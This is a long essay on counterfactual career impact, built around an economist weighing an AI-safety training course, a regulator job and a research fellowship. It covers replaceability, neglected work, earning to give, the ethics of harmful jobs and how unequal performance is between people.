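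Most research isn't very important, though, and important ideas attract more people. The most popular group of proteins gets almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If the annual chance is 10% for an important idea, the chance of twenty years without a rival falls to 12%. Applied to a project with a useful life of ten years, like the economist's course, different annual chances give very different gains:

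| Chance each year that someone else does it | Expected time gained, out of ten years |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 6.2 years |
| 25% | 3.3 years |
| 50% | 1.4 years |

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, conclude that breakthroughs are generally made more than once. They looked at 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced the work they built on, meaning that later researchers tended to cite the new paper without the old one. They counted papers that displaced the same predecessor as versions of one breakthrough. This is a loose test, because two papers can displace the same earlier work and still do quite different things. The study also covers only the most successful research, where Clancy would expect the most rivals.

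Clancy thinks the ideas that depend most on one person are those whose importance becomes clear only in retrospect, which makes it hard to plan a career around them. If the economist can easily convince people that her course is important, she has probably also convinced some who could do it in her place.

#### What she can find out beforehand

Simultaneous discovery is evidence that comes too late to help her decide, but she can look for some signs earlier, such as how long the course has been possible. If the reporting law passed last month, she can infer very little from the absence of a rival, because nobody has had time to start. If it passed five years ago and regulators have been complaining ever since, the gap is more likely to last.

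She can also ask regulators whether anyone else has offered training, and funders may tell her whether they have received similar proposals. Announcing the plan early would help too, since anyone preparing the same course would have a good reason to contact her.

Events in other countries may give her another clue. *Leading The Parade* points out that many countries abolished slavery at around the same time, with little coordination, and infers that particular politicians and activists probably made little difference to the outcome. By the same reasoning, if several foreign regulators have recently set up similar courses, hers would probably be set up soon even without her. The inference is weaker if the later countries copied the first, because the first country's campaigners would then deserve more credit.

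AI safety has its own disputed case, Christiano's work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI models on people's judgments of their answers. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano was sceptical that nobody else would have done it. He thought that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would obviously have done this or something equally good. The argument against his own impact that he found most compelling was about timing. Most of the follow-up work did not go well with the language model GPT-3 and seemed to start working only later, so researchers could have spent the intervening years on methods that suited smaller models and left RLHF until people would have done it anyway.

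If RLHF also led to risky products sooner, Christiano's share of that harm is likewise limited to the effect of RLHF arriving earlier because of him.

### Why nobody is doing it

The reason for neglect affects both how long the gap will last and whether it is worth filling.

| Why the work is undone | What that suggests |
|---|---|
| It has low status | The work may be as useful as it looks, and the gap could last for years |
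| It pays badly | Someone who can live on the salary has few rivals, until a funder raises it |
| Nobody will fund it | Finding the money may matter more than offering to do the work |
| It is hard to explain | Rivals are scarce, but so are supporters and users |
| It has only just become possible | Others will probably start soon, so there is little time to gain |
| It isn't useful | Other people have looked at it and sensibly decided against it |

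The last of these is easy to miss. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* warns that an approach may look new because people tried it years ago, found that it failed and moved on. Before starting, the economist should look for anyone who has trained regulators in another industry and ask how it went.

She may also be wrong that nobody is doing the work. The same guide describes estimates that include all the benefits of a broad goal but only the people who work on it under a narrow label. For example, someone could add up all the benefits of saner decisions in major institutions but count only the people who say they work on "improving institutional decision-making". If the economist counts every benefit of better AI regulation, she also has to count the law firms, universities and government training departments that contribute to it, not only the AI safety charities she knows.

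Work that is hard to explain can be far ahead of its time and still do little good. In the 1940s the geneticist Barbara McClintock argued that some genetic elements change their position on the chromosome. A contributor to *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* recalls that most of her field dismissed the idea until molecular biologists confirmed it in the 1960s and 1970s. She could carry on because the Carnegie Institution had given her a permanent post that didn't depend on her colleagues' approval. People ignored Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance for decades, until several other scientists rediscovered them, so his early start may have made little difference. Early work starts to save time only when people use it, which in the economist's case means when inspectors attend the course.

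Low status and low pay are more encouraging reasons for work to be neglected, because they put people off without making the work any less useful. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* adds jobs that are dangerous, remote or so demanding that people soon leave. A job with high turnover is rarely empty, but nobody stays long enough to do the work that takes experience. Somebody who stays for several years can therefore achieve much more than a series of people who each stay for one. If the job takes six months to learn, four people who each stay a year do two years of useful work between them, while one person who stays all four years does three and a half.

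The civil servant who wrote the post advises being very careful about taking a job that nobody else will take, especially if you don't understand why. Such a job can damage your physical or mental health and make you less effective for the rest of your career. They recommend getting advice from friends and family who love you as well as from other effective altruists, who may be too interested in the job's impact to notice the harm to you. A simpler precaution is to talk to the last two people who left the job.

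### Getting in the way of a better project

So far the rival's course has been as good as the economist's, but the rival's might have been better. 80,000 Hours warns that someone who starts a new project may accidentally stop another person from setting up a better version.

The economist's course may keep the rival's from ever opening, either because a funder decides that the subject is covered or because the rival hears about her course and chooses to work on something else. Suppose the rival had a 70% chance of starting in two years and would have produced 150 units a year rather than 100, for a total of 1,200 over the remaining eight years. The economist's impact is then 1,000 − (0.7 × 1,200), which is 160 instead of 440. If the rival would have produced 200 units a year, her impact is −120, even though everyone who takes her course learns something from it.

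The loss occurs only because her course blocks the better one. If the better course opened on schedule and hers closed, her impact would be 440 again, because she would have filled the two empty years and provided a course in case nobody else ever started one. She can make this more likely by asking for a two-year grant instead of a ten-year one, publishing her teaching materials and telling funders that she would gladly step aside for someone better.

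A bad first attempt can do damage that outlasts the project. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* points out that the more neglected an area is, the more one person affects its course, for better or worse. *New article* (2018), its announcement of that guide, says that the first people in a field have a disproportionate influence on its reputation, on whether others join and on early decisions that may be hard to reverse. If the inspectors in the economist's first class leave thinking that AI safety people don't understand regulation, they may not reply to the next person who offers them a course.

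### Neglected problems, approaches and vacancies

People call a problem neglected when few people work on it, an approach when few people are trying it, and a vacancy when nobody suitable wants it. Each kind of neglect affects a different part of the calculation. When few people work on a problem, v is higher because the easy work is still there. When nobody is trying an approach, whoever starts it may gain several years, but only an unwanted vacancy brings p close to 0.

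Someone can easily establish one of these and assume the others. AI governance is a small field, so the economist may be right that another good researcher would be valuable. But if 400 people apply for the fellowship at GovAI, somebody will certainly fill it, and the size of the field says nothing about how much better she would be than the runner-up. (Being the obvious best candidate in a small specialism can itself mislead, as the simulated labour market showed.)

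A field with few workers and hundreds of applicants for each job has too few jobs. It may lack money, managers who can supervise new staff, or organisations willing to hire. The economist might then add more by starting something that employs three of the other applicants than by taking an existing job herself. Her course would be one way to do this, provided she can raise money that wouldn't otherwise go to another employer in the field.

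Popular problems can also have neglected parts. Medicine is a crowded profession, but a remote practice may still search for years without finding a doctor. A new method can also open up new work in an old field. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* gives the example of fracking, which made new deposits of oil and gas accessible after the industry had spent a long time extracting the easy ones. The guide advises treating the neglected part as a separate problem and counting only the value and the workers that belong to it.

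Some neglected work has no job opening. In a comment under *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, the civil servant thought that the most impactful civil service job would be one they had created for themselves. Someone who has worked in a policy area for a while can often make the case that a new piece of work needs doing and that they are the right person to do it. The economist might do this without leaving the finance ministry, by persuading her manager to let her teach inspectors one day a week. Dozens of people could do the rest of her job, but perhaps none of them would have thought to suggest the teaching.

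## Doing the job differently from the person who would otherwise hold it

Suppose the regulator that will receive the accident reports advertises a job drafting the rules on what AI companies must report and how quickly. Many people could do this competently, and the regulator is sure to hire one of them, so p is close to 1. If the economist takes the job, the difference she makes in it is v − n, which depends on how often she would choose differently from the next-best candidate and whether her choices would be better.

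### Estimating the difference

She can split v − n into four factors:

v − n = decisions open to discretion × chance she would choose differently × chance her choice stands × average difference in value

Say the job involves 40 decisions a year that existing rules leave open, such as which faults count as serious. She would decide 15% of them differently, which makes six. Three officials have to approve each decision, and each of them agrees 80% of the time, so about half of her choices stand. If each of those does 2 units more good than the candidate's choice would have done, then:

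40 × 0.15 × 0.5 × 2 = 6

But her ideas might be bad ones. If she insists on short deadlines, companies may send in so many trivial reports that inspectors overlook the serious ones. With each choice doing 2 units less good than the candidate's:

40 × 0.15 × 0.5 × (−2) = −6

More discretion or more cooperative superiors would only increase the harm.

Being good at the job isn't enough to make the last factor positive, because the next-best candidate is probably good at it too. Suppose every decision has one right and one wrong answer, and the economist and the candidate each get 80% of them right, independently of each other. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so her different choices would gain nothing on average. If the candidate got only 60% right, the economist would be right in 73% of their disagreements. So she needs some reason to think she is better than the candidate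 on the points where they differ.

The factors also affect each other, because superiors check an unusual draft more closely than an ordinary one. If each of the three officials approved only half of her unusual choices, one in eight would remain, and the estimate would fall from 6 to 1.5.

She still has to add m, the value of what the candidate does elsewhere, and subtract a, the value of her own next option. If she thinks the candidate's priorities are harmful, m may be negative, because the candidate will take those priorities to another job.

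### Values, priorities, information and method

Two officials with the same facts can disagree because they value different things. One may care more about the cost to companies, the other about the risk to the public. Discussion often won't settle this, so it matters who holds the post. Because values differ, someone with the candidate's values could also do the economist's calculation and get −6 where the economist gets 6.

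People with the same values may still have different priorities. The journalist in the 80,000 Hours example writes a tenth of their articles on neglected topics, which is five a year if they write 50. The journalist's impact is the value of those five articles minus the value of the five ordinary ones they would otherwise have written. A journalist can write these articles without changing the newspaper or persuading many colleagues.

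Better information can matter just as much. Before Covid-19, British planners ranked pandemic influenza as the most likely and most damaging risk, according to Medical Xpress (2020), and the country had an extensive pandemic plan. As in the civil servant's example, an official who knew more about other threats might have widened that plan. The UK government has since promised a strategy that prepares for different scenarios, so the official's contribution would have been to broaden the planning several years sooner. Information is also the easiest advantage to pass on. If it is the economist's only advantage, she could send what she knows to whoever gets the job. She needs to take the job herself only if that person would ignore her or if the knowledge takes years to acquire.

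Officials can also share an aim but use different methods. Econlib's *Henderson on pandemic planning*, a critical blog post, describes how Carter Mecher and Richard Hatchett, neither of whom had a background in epidemiology, led the team that planned for a pandemic under President George W. Bush. The epidemiologist Donald Henderson distrusted central plans based on hypothetical models, but Mecher and Hatchett adopted a model that had begun as a high-school science project. The plan was still available to the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived more than a decade later. Their choice lasted, but whether their impact was positive depends on whether the plan was good, which people dispute.

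Crawford (2024), who writes about the history of progress, points out in *How to choose what to work on* that a crowded field may still need someone new if everyone in it is taking the wrong approach. He suggests choosing something that you can't stop thinking about, that you believe is important even if you can't convince others, and that you don't see other people approaching as you would. Ideally, you are confused about why nobody is doing it, and stay confused as you learn more.

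That last condition is the most useful, because a bad idea can be as absorbing as a good one. The economist's confusion might end as soon as an inspector explains why an obvious reform failed. One of Crawford's examples suggests another weakness in the test. In 2013 he chose to build Fieldbook, a cross between a spreadsheet and a database. The company failed, but he thinks the success of Airtable and Notion proved that the idea was right. Their success also suggests that people would have got a similar product without him. For a job that will be filled anyway, the test should compare you with the next-best candidate, because the economist might disagree with everyone now at the regulator but agree with the other finalist.

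### Earning to give

Someone can make a difference in an ordinary job by donating much of the salary. Taking a well-paid job for this purpose is called earning to give. Sophie, the donor in MacAskill's example, would use her salary very differently from her replacement, and no superior can overrule her donations. The second and third factors are therefore close to 1, and her impact depends almost entirely on how much good the donations do.

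MacAskill gives four reasons for thinking that Sophie would do more good this way than by working for a charity:

- The $100,000 she gives away each year could pay two charity workers $50,000 each.
- She can give to the best charity she knows, while she can only work for one that offers her a job. He cites an estimate that the best health programmes in poor countries do 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one.
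- If she later learns that another cause is more important, she can redirect her donations more easily than she could change careers.
- She is easier to replace as a charity worker than as a donor.

He roughly estimates that Sophie makes 40 times as much difference by donating as she would by taking the charity job. Her donations fund two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective, and half the good she would have done in the job would have happened anyway, which gives 2 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40.

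Most of that 40 comes from assuming she can fund a much better charity than she can work for. If the better charity would hire her, the advantage falls to 4. It falls further if the charity can't find two good people to employ with her money.

In July 2015, 80,000 Hours announced that only a small proportion of people should earn to give in the long term. *If you want to do the most good*, a philosophy blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, reports that MacAskill explained this change in advice by saying effective altruist organisations were finding it harder to get talent than money. He also admitted that promoting earning to give so heavily had been "a marketing strategy".

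### Harmful jobs

MacAskill also defends the more controversial claim that it is often ethically better to earn money for donations in a morally controversial career than in an innocuous one that pays less. He has in mind petrochemicals, the arms industry and some kinds of finance, such as speculation that makes wheat prices less stable. He excludes careers he calls reprehensible, such as working as a hitman or a drug dealer.

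One objection to Sophie taking the petrochemical engineering job is that it is wrong to harm some people in order to help others, just as a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five. MacAskill replies that her case is different because, if she turned the job down, someone else would take it and the company would emit just as much carbon dioxide. Taking the job therefore makes nobody worse off, and her donations help others. She might even reduce emissions slightly, because she cares about them and the typical engineer doesn't.

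This defence does not cover a wheat trader, who makes different trades from her replacement and so harms different people. MacAskill argues that she foresees this harm but does not intend it. If she does less harm than her replacement, she resembles someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. If she does as much harm or more, her donations must do far more good than her trades do harm. His example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them inefficient, and used the money he made to save 1,200 Jews.

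In his 2015 correction for 80,000 Hours, Todd rejected "someone else would do it" as an excuse for harm. In his example, a hitman is about to shoot someone, and you shoot the victim just beforehand. Your shot has almost no counterfactual impact, because the victim would have died anyway, but it is still wrong. So you can't tell whether an act is permissible just by comparing the world where you do it with the world where you don't.

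The post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre objects that replaceability could be used to justify anything. A drug dealer could also claim that someone else would sell the drugs and spend the profits less generously. The Colombian drug lord Pablo Escobar, for example, built houses, schools and health centres. MacAskill had argued that a morally sensitive person could hardly bring themselves to do such work, and that it would damage philanthropy's reputation. The post replies that people who do terrible things usually think of themselves as good, and that some drug dealers are more popular than bankers.

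In a comment under the post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggested that it is reasonable to consider replaceability for traders who stay within the law, because they at most contribute to indirect harm, whereas hitmen directly violate people's rights. The post's author replied with a case of ten hitmen who each give the victim a dose of poison too small to kill on its own. Together they commit murder, so sharing the blame among many people does not excuse any of them. But all ten intend the victim to die, while the wheat trader does not intend anyone to go hungry, so the case does not refute MacAskill's point about side effects.

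80,000 Hours became much more cautious. Its article *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, first published in 2017, advises against nearly all work that directly causes serious harm, even if the benefits seem greater. People tend to overestimate the benefits and overlook hidden harms, such as damage to the reputation of everyone they work with. They can often find a similar job that does no harm.

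Its main example is someone in finance who earns $200,000 a year and gives $50,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation. It estimates that the donation does as much good as giving $4 million to random Americans, while an average finance worker costs the economy about $70,000, so the benefit is about 57 times the harm. It suggests that many people would want a ratio of about 100 before accepting the harm on that basis alone. Below that, it suggests asking whether the harm is a means to your end, whether the people affected have consented and whether anyone is being exploited. A hedge fund that beats wealthy investors who understand the risks passes this test, but selling mortgages to people who can't afford them while hiding the risks does not.

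Averages can hide very bad jobs, though. 80,000 Hours thinks that some bank executives who oversaw poor lending before the 2008 crisis probably did more harm than donating their income could have offset. It also rules out committing fraud to donate more, and mentions the charges against the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. It recommends caution and outside advice for anyone who joins a harmful industry to improve it. Some safety-minded staff at frontier AI companies see their own jobs as improving a harmful industry from within.

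### Integrity

Some people would think it wrong for them to take certain jobs, even if doing so reduced the total harm. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job at a factory that makes them. If he refuses, someone much keener on the work will take it. The discretion estimate favours accepting the job and working slowly. Williams thought that George's deepest commitments gave him a strong reason to refuse.

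MacAskill grants this but thinks few graduates are in George's position, since many have no deep objection to finance or oil. A climate campaigner who refuses to work for an oil company may be making a mistake if the salary would let them do more for the climate. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing, and MacAskill thinks he showed more integrity than if he had refused. This argument would be harder to make for a pacifist who sells weapons to pay for malaria nets, because Engels was funding the cause his job offended and the pacifist would be funding a different one.

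In *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, Cholbi argues that a career shapes who a person becomes, much as marriage does, so nobody is obliged to choose the career that does the most good. A job need only let them do their fair share. His example is Gina, a biochemist who could lobby for approval of a drug that would save hundreds of babies a year but would rather do research. Cholbi thinks it is permissible for her to turn down the lobbying job, partly because several of her classmates could do it. MacAskill could accept all of this, because he asks which career is ethically preferable, not which one anybody is obliged to take.

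### How much the person in the post matters

A large study of Russian government purchasing suggests that officials can have substantial influence even when they follow detailed rules. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, analysed 16 million purchases. They concentrated on standard goods, for which an official's task is simply to pay the lowest price the rules allow. They used the text of the contracts to group purchases of the same item. Many officials bought for several organisations, and many organisations used several officials, so the researchers could separate the effect of the official from that of the organisation.

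Differences between individual officials explained about a fifth of the variation in prices, and differences between organisations explained about as much, for a total of 39%. Best and colleagues estimate that if the worst quarter of buyers became as good as those at the 75th percentile, Russia would save about 12% of its procurement spending, or $10 billion a year.

The effect of a policy also depended on who carried it out. Under one rule, winning bidders who supplied foreign goods received only 85% of their bid. The rule cut prices by 12% among the least effective quarter of officials and by 0.7% among the most effective. The officials all had the same task, so the study by Best and colleagues is better evidence that ability matters than that aims matter. But if officials can make this much difference when buying standard goods, the economist could probably make some difference when drafting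 rules.

Studies of national leaders suggest that how much difference a leader makes depends on how free they are to act. This is hard to measure because a bad economy can itself bring down a leader. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by comparing economic growth before and after the deaths of 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. A leader one standard deviation better than average raised growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. The effect appeared in autocracies, especially where leaders faced few constraints, but not in democracies.

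Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, instead measured how closely changes in growth matched changes of leader, then shuffled the order of each country's leaders 1,000 times to see how close a match they would get by chance. They attributed about 24% of the variation in growth within countries to leaders, but again found little evidence of an effect in democracies.

These studies measure the difference between one leader and another, and the economist needs to know the same thing about herself and the other finalist. Even a powerful office will show no effect if its holders are all alike. Jones and Olken warn that their test would miss the influence of leaders who resemble their successors, and Berry and Fowler suggest that democracies may choose leaders of more consistent quality.

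The results also vary with what researchers measure. Berry and Fowler found that American governors affected state revenue and federal aid, accounting for roughly 18% to 20% of the variation. They found little evidence that governors affected income or employment, and also little evidence that chief executives affect their firms' performance. Miller's *Swineherds and Hogs on Ice* applied the same technique to the chief judges of American state supreme courts and found no evidence that their personal leadership affected how often the judges agreed. Governors have a lot of say over budgets, while a chief judge's colleagues each have their own vote. The economist would therefore do better to estimate her effect on the rules she drafts than on the number of accidents in the whole industry.

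### Why the difference is often smaller than it looks

Employers tend to choose people who fit in. The same panel would interview the economist and the other finalist and might favour both for the same reasons. She may disagree with current staff on 15% of open decisions but with the other finalist on only 5%, which cuts the original estimate from 6 to 2. If she got the job by hiding her views, her superiors may block more of her choices once they find out.

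People also change to suit their jobs. MacAskill accepts that someone earning to give might adopt the values of wealthy colleagues and stop donating. He suggests declaring your plans publicly or even signing a legally binding deed to donate. These commitments work for donations because anyone can check the amount, but the economist can't bind herself in the same way to keep caring about reporting deadlines.

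Suppose she makes 10 discretionary decisions in her first year and 50 in her fifth. At first she has a 15% chance of making each one differently, but that chance falls by a fifth each year. On average, she then makes 1.5 decisions differently in the first year and only about 3 in the fifth. Some of that decline may be good, because some of her early opinions may have been wrong. If she writes down at the start what evidence would change her mind, she can later tell whether she learned something or just got used to the place.

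Her impact also depends on her successor. If a rule would do 2 units of good over ten years but the next official repeals it after three, it does about 0.6. She could make her rules harder to repeal, for example by getting companies to build their reporting systems around them, but this would also make her mistakes last longer.

She may well be overconfident. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made 63,130 judgments about how likely statements were to be true. Statements they rated 90% likely were true only 58% of the time. Almost all the officials (96%) would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

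Suppose the economist is 90% sure of each of the three choices that stand, and that each does 2 units of good if she is right and 2 of harm if she is wrong. She expects the three to do 3 × (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2) = 4.8 units of good on balance. If she is right only 58% of the time, the expected total is about 1 unit.

The surveys tested quick intuitions, and officials may do better with more time and colleagues to check their work. Friedman cites an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were not confident enough. He also found that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence.

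Before she applies, the economist could test herself on twenty decisions that the regulator made a few years ago. She would write down what she would have chosen and how sure she is, then find out how each decision turned out. If she persuades another likely applicant to do the same, she will also learn how often they disagree and which of them tends to be right when they do.

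## Doing work that few people can do well

Suppose the economist and the runner-up for the GovAI fellowship would study the same question and reach the same conclusions, but the economist's paper would be clearer and more likely to persuade an official. GovAI will certainly fill the post, so the difference she makes is v − n, as it was at the regulator. Here, n is low only if the runner-up is much less able than she is.

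Suppose a researcher could write a paper worth 60 where the next-best person would write one worth 30, or a paper worth 95 where the next-best person would write one worth 94. She would make more difference with the first paper, because it would add 30 and the second would add 1.

She can't see the other applicants, but their number and how widely ability at this kind of work varies can give her some idea of how far ahead the best of them is likely to be.

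### How far ahead the best applicant is

Most people are close to average height, and nobody is ten times taller than anyone else. If ability follows the same pattern, called a normal distribution, the best of ten applicants is on average 0.54 standard deviations better than the second best. The gap shrinks to 0.36 with 100 applicants and about 0.29 with 1,000, because a larger pool contains more people who are nearly as good as the best.

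Very high scores may be more common than that. Suppose scores follow an exponential distribution, with the share of people above a given score halving every seven points. The winner's average lead is then the same however high the runner-up scores, so more applicants raise both scores without narrowing the average gap.

Some quantities, such as wealth, have an even heavier tail, called a Pareto distribution:

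chance of scoring above x = (lowest score ÷ x)^α

A smaller α makes extreme scores more common. Whatever the runner-up scores, the chance that the winner's score is more than r times as high is 1 ÷ r^α. Averaging over all the possible ratios gives, for any α above 1:

average of (winner's score ÷ runner-up's score) = α ÷ (α − 1)

With α at 2, the winner is on average twice as good as the runner-up, whether ten people apply or ten thousand. With α at 3, the winner is on average 1.5 times as good. But these averages are raised by a few cases in which the winner is far better. With α at 2, the winner is less than 1.41 times as good half the time, and the runner-up would on average achieve two-thirds of what the winner would, rather than half.

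The table shows the average lead of the best applicant over the second in pools where the average applicant would achieve 10.

| Distribution of ability | 10 applicants | 100 applicants | 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with a standard deviation of 2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Exponential | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pareto, with α = 2 | 14 | 44 | 140 |

80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) describes simulations with normal and log-normal distributions of ability. In the log-normal pools, the best applicant's lead grew as more people applied, but it stayed constant when the spread of ability was smaller. A lead can grow in absolute terms while shrinking in proportion. In a typical log-normal pool, where the logarithm of ability has a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten applicants is about 1.7 times as good as the second, while the best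 of 1,000 is only about 1.3 times as good as the second.

So the person at the top of a long list of applicants may still be hard to replace, though a longer list makes it harder to come first. Someone two standard deviations above the average has an 81% chance of being the best of ten applicants, but only a 10% chance of being the best of 100. More competition reduces the economist's chance of an offer, but if she gets one, the number of other applicants isn't a reason to turn it down.

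When an employer hires several people at once, the gap between applicants near the cut-off is much smaller. In the log-normal simulation, the difference between the tenth and eleventh applicants was a twentieth of the difference between the top two. If GovAI took ten fellows and the economist came tenth, the person she kept out would be almost as good. If she came first and declined, the eleventh applicant would get a place, and GovAI would lose the whole difference between first and eleventh.

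The simulations also assume that applicants are a random sample, which they rarely are. People who would be bad at the job tend not to apply, and the most talented may be looking for more senior jobs. Both tendencies would make the finalists more alike than the profession as a whole.

### How unequal people's output is

Daniel and Todd reviewed research from several fields in *How much does performance differ between people?* In less complex jobs, such as cook or mail carrier, the best 1% of workers produced between 3% and 3.7% of the output, so each did three to four times as much as the average worker. In fields such as science, media sales and start-ups, the best 1% accounted for anywhere from 4% to more than 80%. In one sample of start-ups, about 1% of the founders held 80% of the equity, according to 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021).

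Lawyers and doctors seem to fall in between. Relative to average performance, performance in such jobs varied about 1.5 times as much as in jobs of medium complexity.

*normal density is not fractal* (2012), a blog post, discusses research on 198 samples covering 633,263 people, in which performance looked much more like a Pareto distribution than a normal one. The blogger found this fairly convincing but doubted that Pareto was the right choice for every measure. A baseball player's batting average, for example, can't go above 1, so no player's average can be a hundred times higher than a decent player's. Similarly, a score out of ten from GovAI's interviewers wouldn't show a very large difference between two finalists, even if there were one.

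Past results can also be very unequal even when no one could have predicted them, as in a lottery where one ticket wins nearly all the money but every ticket had the same chance. An employer choosing between two people needs to know how much their future work will differ, and there is less evidence on that than on past results. The best evidence comes from science, where scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, predict later publications, and past citations predict future ones.

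A comment under Daniel and Todd's post gives an example from outside science. A Canadian programme rated inventions for a small fee, and its ratings could be checked because many inventors went ahead despite bad ones. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55% succeeded commercially, while none with the lowest rating did. Another commenter took this to mean that the assessors could pick out the top 2% but could hardly rank the rest of the top 20%, which is closer to choosing between two finalists.

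Daniel and Todd still guess that large, partly predictable differences are common in complex work whose results can spread without limit. But they call this debatable, and the review made them slightly less confident.

#### Why citations and income exaggerate

Nearly everyone who needs an economics textbook buys one of the best few. An author whose book is 5% better than its rival might sell and earn ten times as much. If that author had never written it, most of the students would have used the rival book and learned almost as much. For each of those students, the author's counterfactual impact is only the 5% improvement over the rival book.

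Citations work in much the same way, because researchers often cite whichever paper everyone else cites. One of Daniel and Todd's readers asked whether a funder should pay a thousand times more for the researcher who gets a thousand times more citations, when the next-best researcher's work is probably not much worse.

This applies to the economist's fellowship. An official with time to read only one paper on accident reporting might pick hers because it is slightly better than another. Without hers, the official would have read the other paper and drafted nearly the same rule. A small difference in quality matters more when it decides whether something happens at all, as with the fundraiser whose donor gives either $1 million or nothing.

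### Weiler's objection

Weiler's *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution* (2024) argues against the idea that some people do hundreds of times more good than others. (A power law is a heavy-tailed pattern like the Pareto distribution.) Most outcomes depend on many people, including those who helped a person to act and those who acted on what that person did. If the economist's paper leads to a better rule, some of the credit belongs to her teachers, the official, the official's manager and the inspectors who enforce the rule. When the credit is divided among all of them, no one person's share is likely to be enormous.

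Weiler accepts that it matters a great deal whether an action helps, does nothing or does harm, but objects to claims of huge differences among actions that clearly help.

Weiler also worries that the idea can make teaching, nursing or ordinary civil service work look pointless, along with acts such as voting that matter only when many people do them. It can also encourage people who believe they are exceptional to neglect their colleagues, ignore ordinary rules of decent behaviour or work until they burn out. Weiler would rather people asked what contributions a community needs, which of them it lacks, and which they are well placed to make.

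One reply is that dividing credit is different from comparing two worlds. Suppose a new law will pass only if ten particular people all support it. If they share the credit equally, each gets a tenth of the law. But the law would fail without any one of them, so each person's counterfactual impact is the whole law. These impacts add up to ten laws, which would be absurd if they were shares of credit, but each one is the difference between a world with that person's support and a world without it. Weiler partly accepts this, and agrees that comparing the marginal benefits of two competing actions can be useful.

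The example doesn't support the power law, though. All ten people have the same impact, however talented they are, and if one drops out, the other nine achieve nothing. Someone who relies on others this heavily can't predict their impact from their ability alone.

Todd gives a better reply in the comments under his post with Daniel. Output can be heavy-tailed even when talent is not, if it depends on several abilities multiplied together. Neither reply shows how large the differences are in AI safety. Weiler's essay was originally titled "There are no massive differences in impact between individuals". Weiler changed the title after a reader questioned whether it matched the argument, and now says that some of the conclusions were too strong. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how far to trust the larger estimates, and a person choosing between two jobs doesn't need to resolve it.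 The economist only needs to know how much better she would be than the runner-up.

### Rare combinations and empty posts

Few people are the best in the world at anything. In a personal essay on choosing what to work on, Brewer points out that it is easier to be unusually good at two or three things that seldom go together. If one person in twenty is good enough at economics and one in twenty at explaining AI models, and the two skills are unrelated, only one person in 400 is good enough at both. With a third such skill, it is one in 8,000. Combinations are less rare when the skills tend to go together. For example, someone who writes clear economics papers can probably write clear rules too.

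A combination of skills helps only if the job needs all of them. Suppose the economist scores 7 for economics and 7 for technical understanding, and another finalist scores 10 and 3. If each task in the fellowship used only one skill, the scores would add up to 14 for her and 13 for the other finalist. But if every paper needs both skills, so that the scores multiply, she gets 49 and the other finalist gets 30. The other finalist should then work on technical understanding, because one more point there would raise the result to 40, while one more point in economics would raise it only to 33.

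Work that fails if any one step fails has the same effect. Economists call this O-ring production, after the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. If getting a rule adopted takes ten steps, someone who gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in about 60% of cases, while someone who gets each right 90% of the time succeeds in about 35%. The two would look almost equally good on any single step, and a short work test usually covers only one.

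A job can also require so much skill that nobody else qualifies. Some employers told 80,000 Hours that they sometimes leave a post unfilled when their top candidate says no. If supervising a fellow takes away 3 points of GovAI's other work and the runner-up would produce only 2, GovAI does better to leave the post empty. The economist's impact is then v − a, as it is for neglected work, but more money or publicity won't fill the post, because somebody would have to train more people first.

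In surveys from the late 2010s, organisations in the effective altruism movement typically said they would need hundreds of thousands of dollars for each year of work to make up for losing a recent hire. Those figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they were easy to misread even then, because they include the costs of running a new search and waiting for the replacement to learn the job. Those costs don't arise when an applicant turns down an offer and the runner-up is still available.

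By the 2020 interview with Koehler and colleagues, Todd wanted to drop the phrase "talent constraint". People had taken it to mean that any bright graduate would be valuable, but employers were short of particular skills and of managers who could train newcomers. New graduates without a specialism may have found it harder to get these jobs than in 2016.

Todd also explained how a hire could be worth much more than their salary. Many organisations pay staff on fixed scales, so a lab may pay two researchers the same even if one produces several times as many papers. He thought the top candidate could plausibly have twice the impact of the marginal one. If so, an employer that values the top candidate's work at $300,000 a year would lose $150,000 a year if that candidate said no and it hired the marginal one instead.

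### What a job offer tells you

An offer shows that an employer ranked someone first. It doesn't show that they were the best, because tests and interviews measure ability badly.

Suppose half of the variation in GovAI's test scores comes from ability and half from luck, such as a question that happened to suit one applicant. Then on average only half of any lead reflects ability. If GovAI estimates the economist's work at 10 and the runner-up's at 6, she should expect a true gap of about 2 rather than 4. With 100 applicants and normally distributed ability, the person who came first has only about a 60% chance of being better than the person who came second.

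Rejections are just as unreliable. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a model of a job market where some employers are good at judging applicants and others hire at random. Even the employers with good judgment overlook some great candidates and hire some who don't fit. Rejected applicants move on to the next employer, so the weakest keep turning up in applicant pools. An offer from an employer that sees mostly applicants others have rejected is therefore weaker evidence of ability than an offer from one that strong applicants try first.

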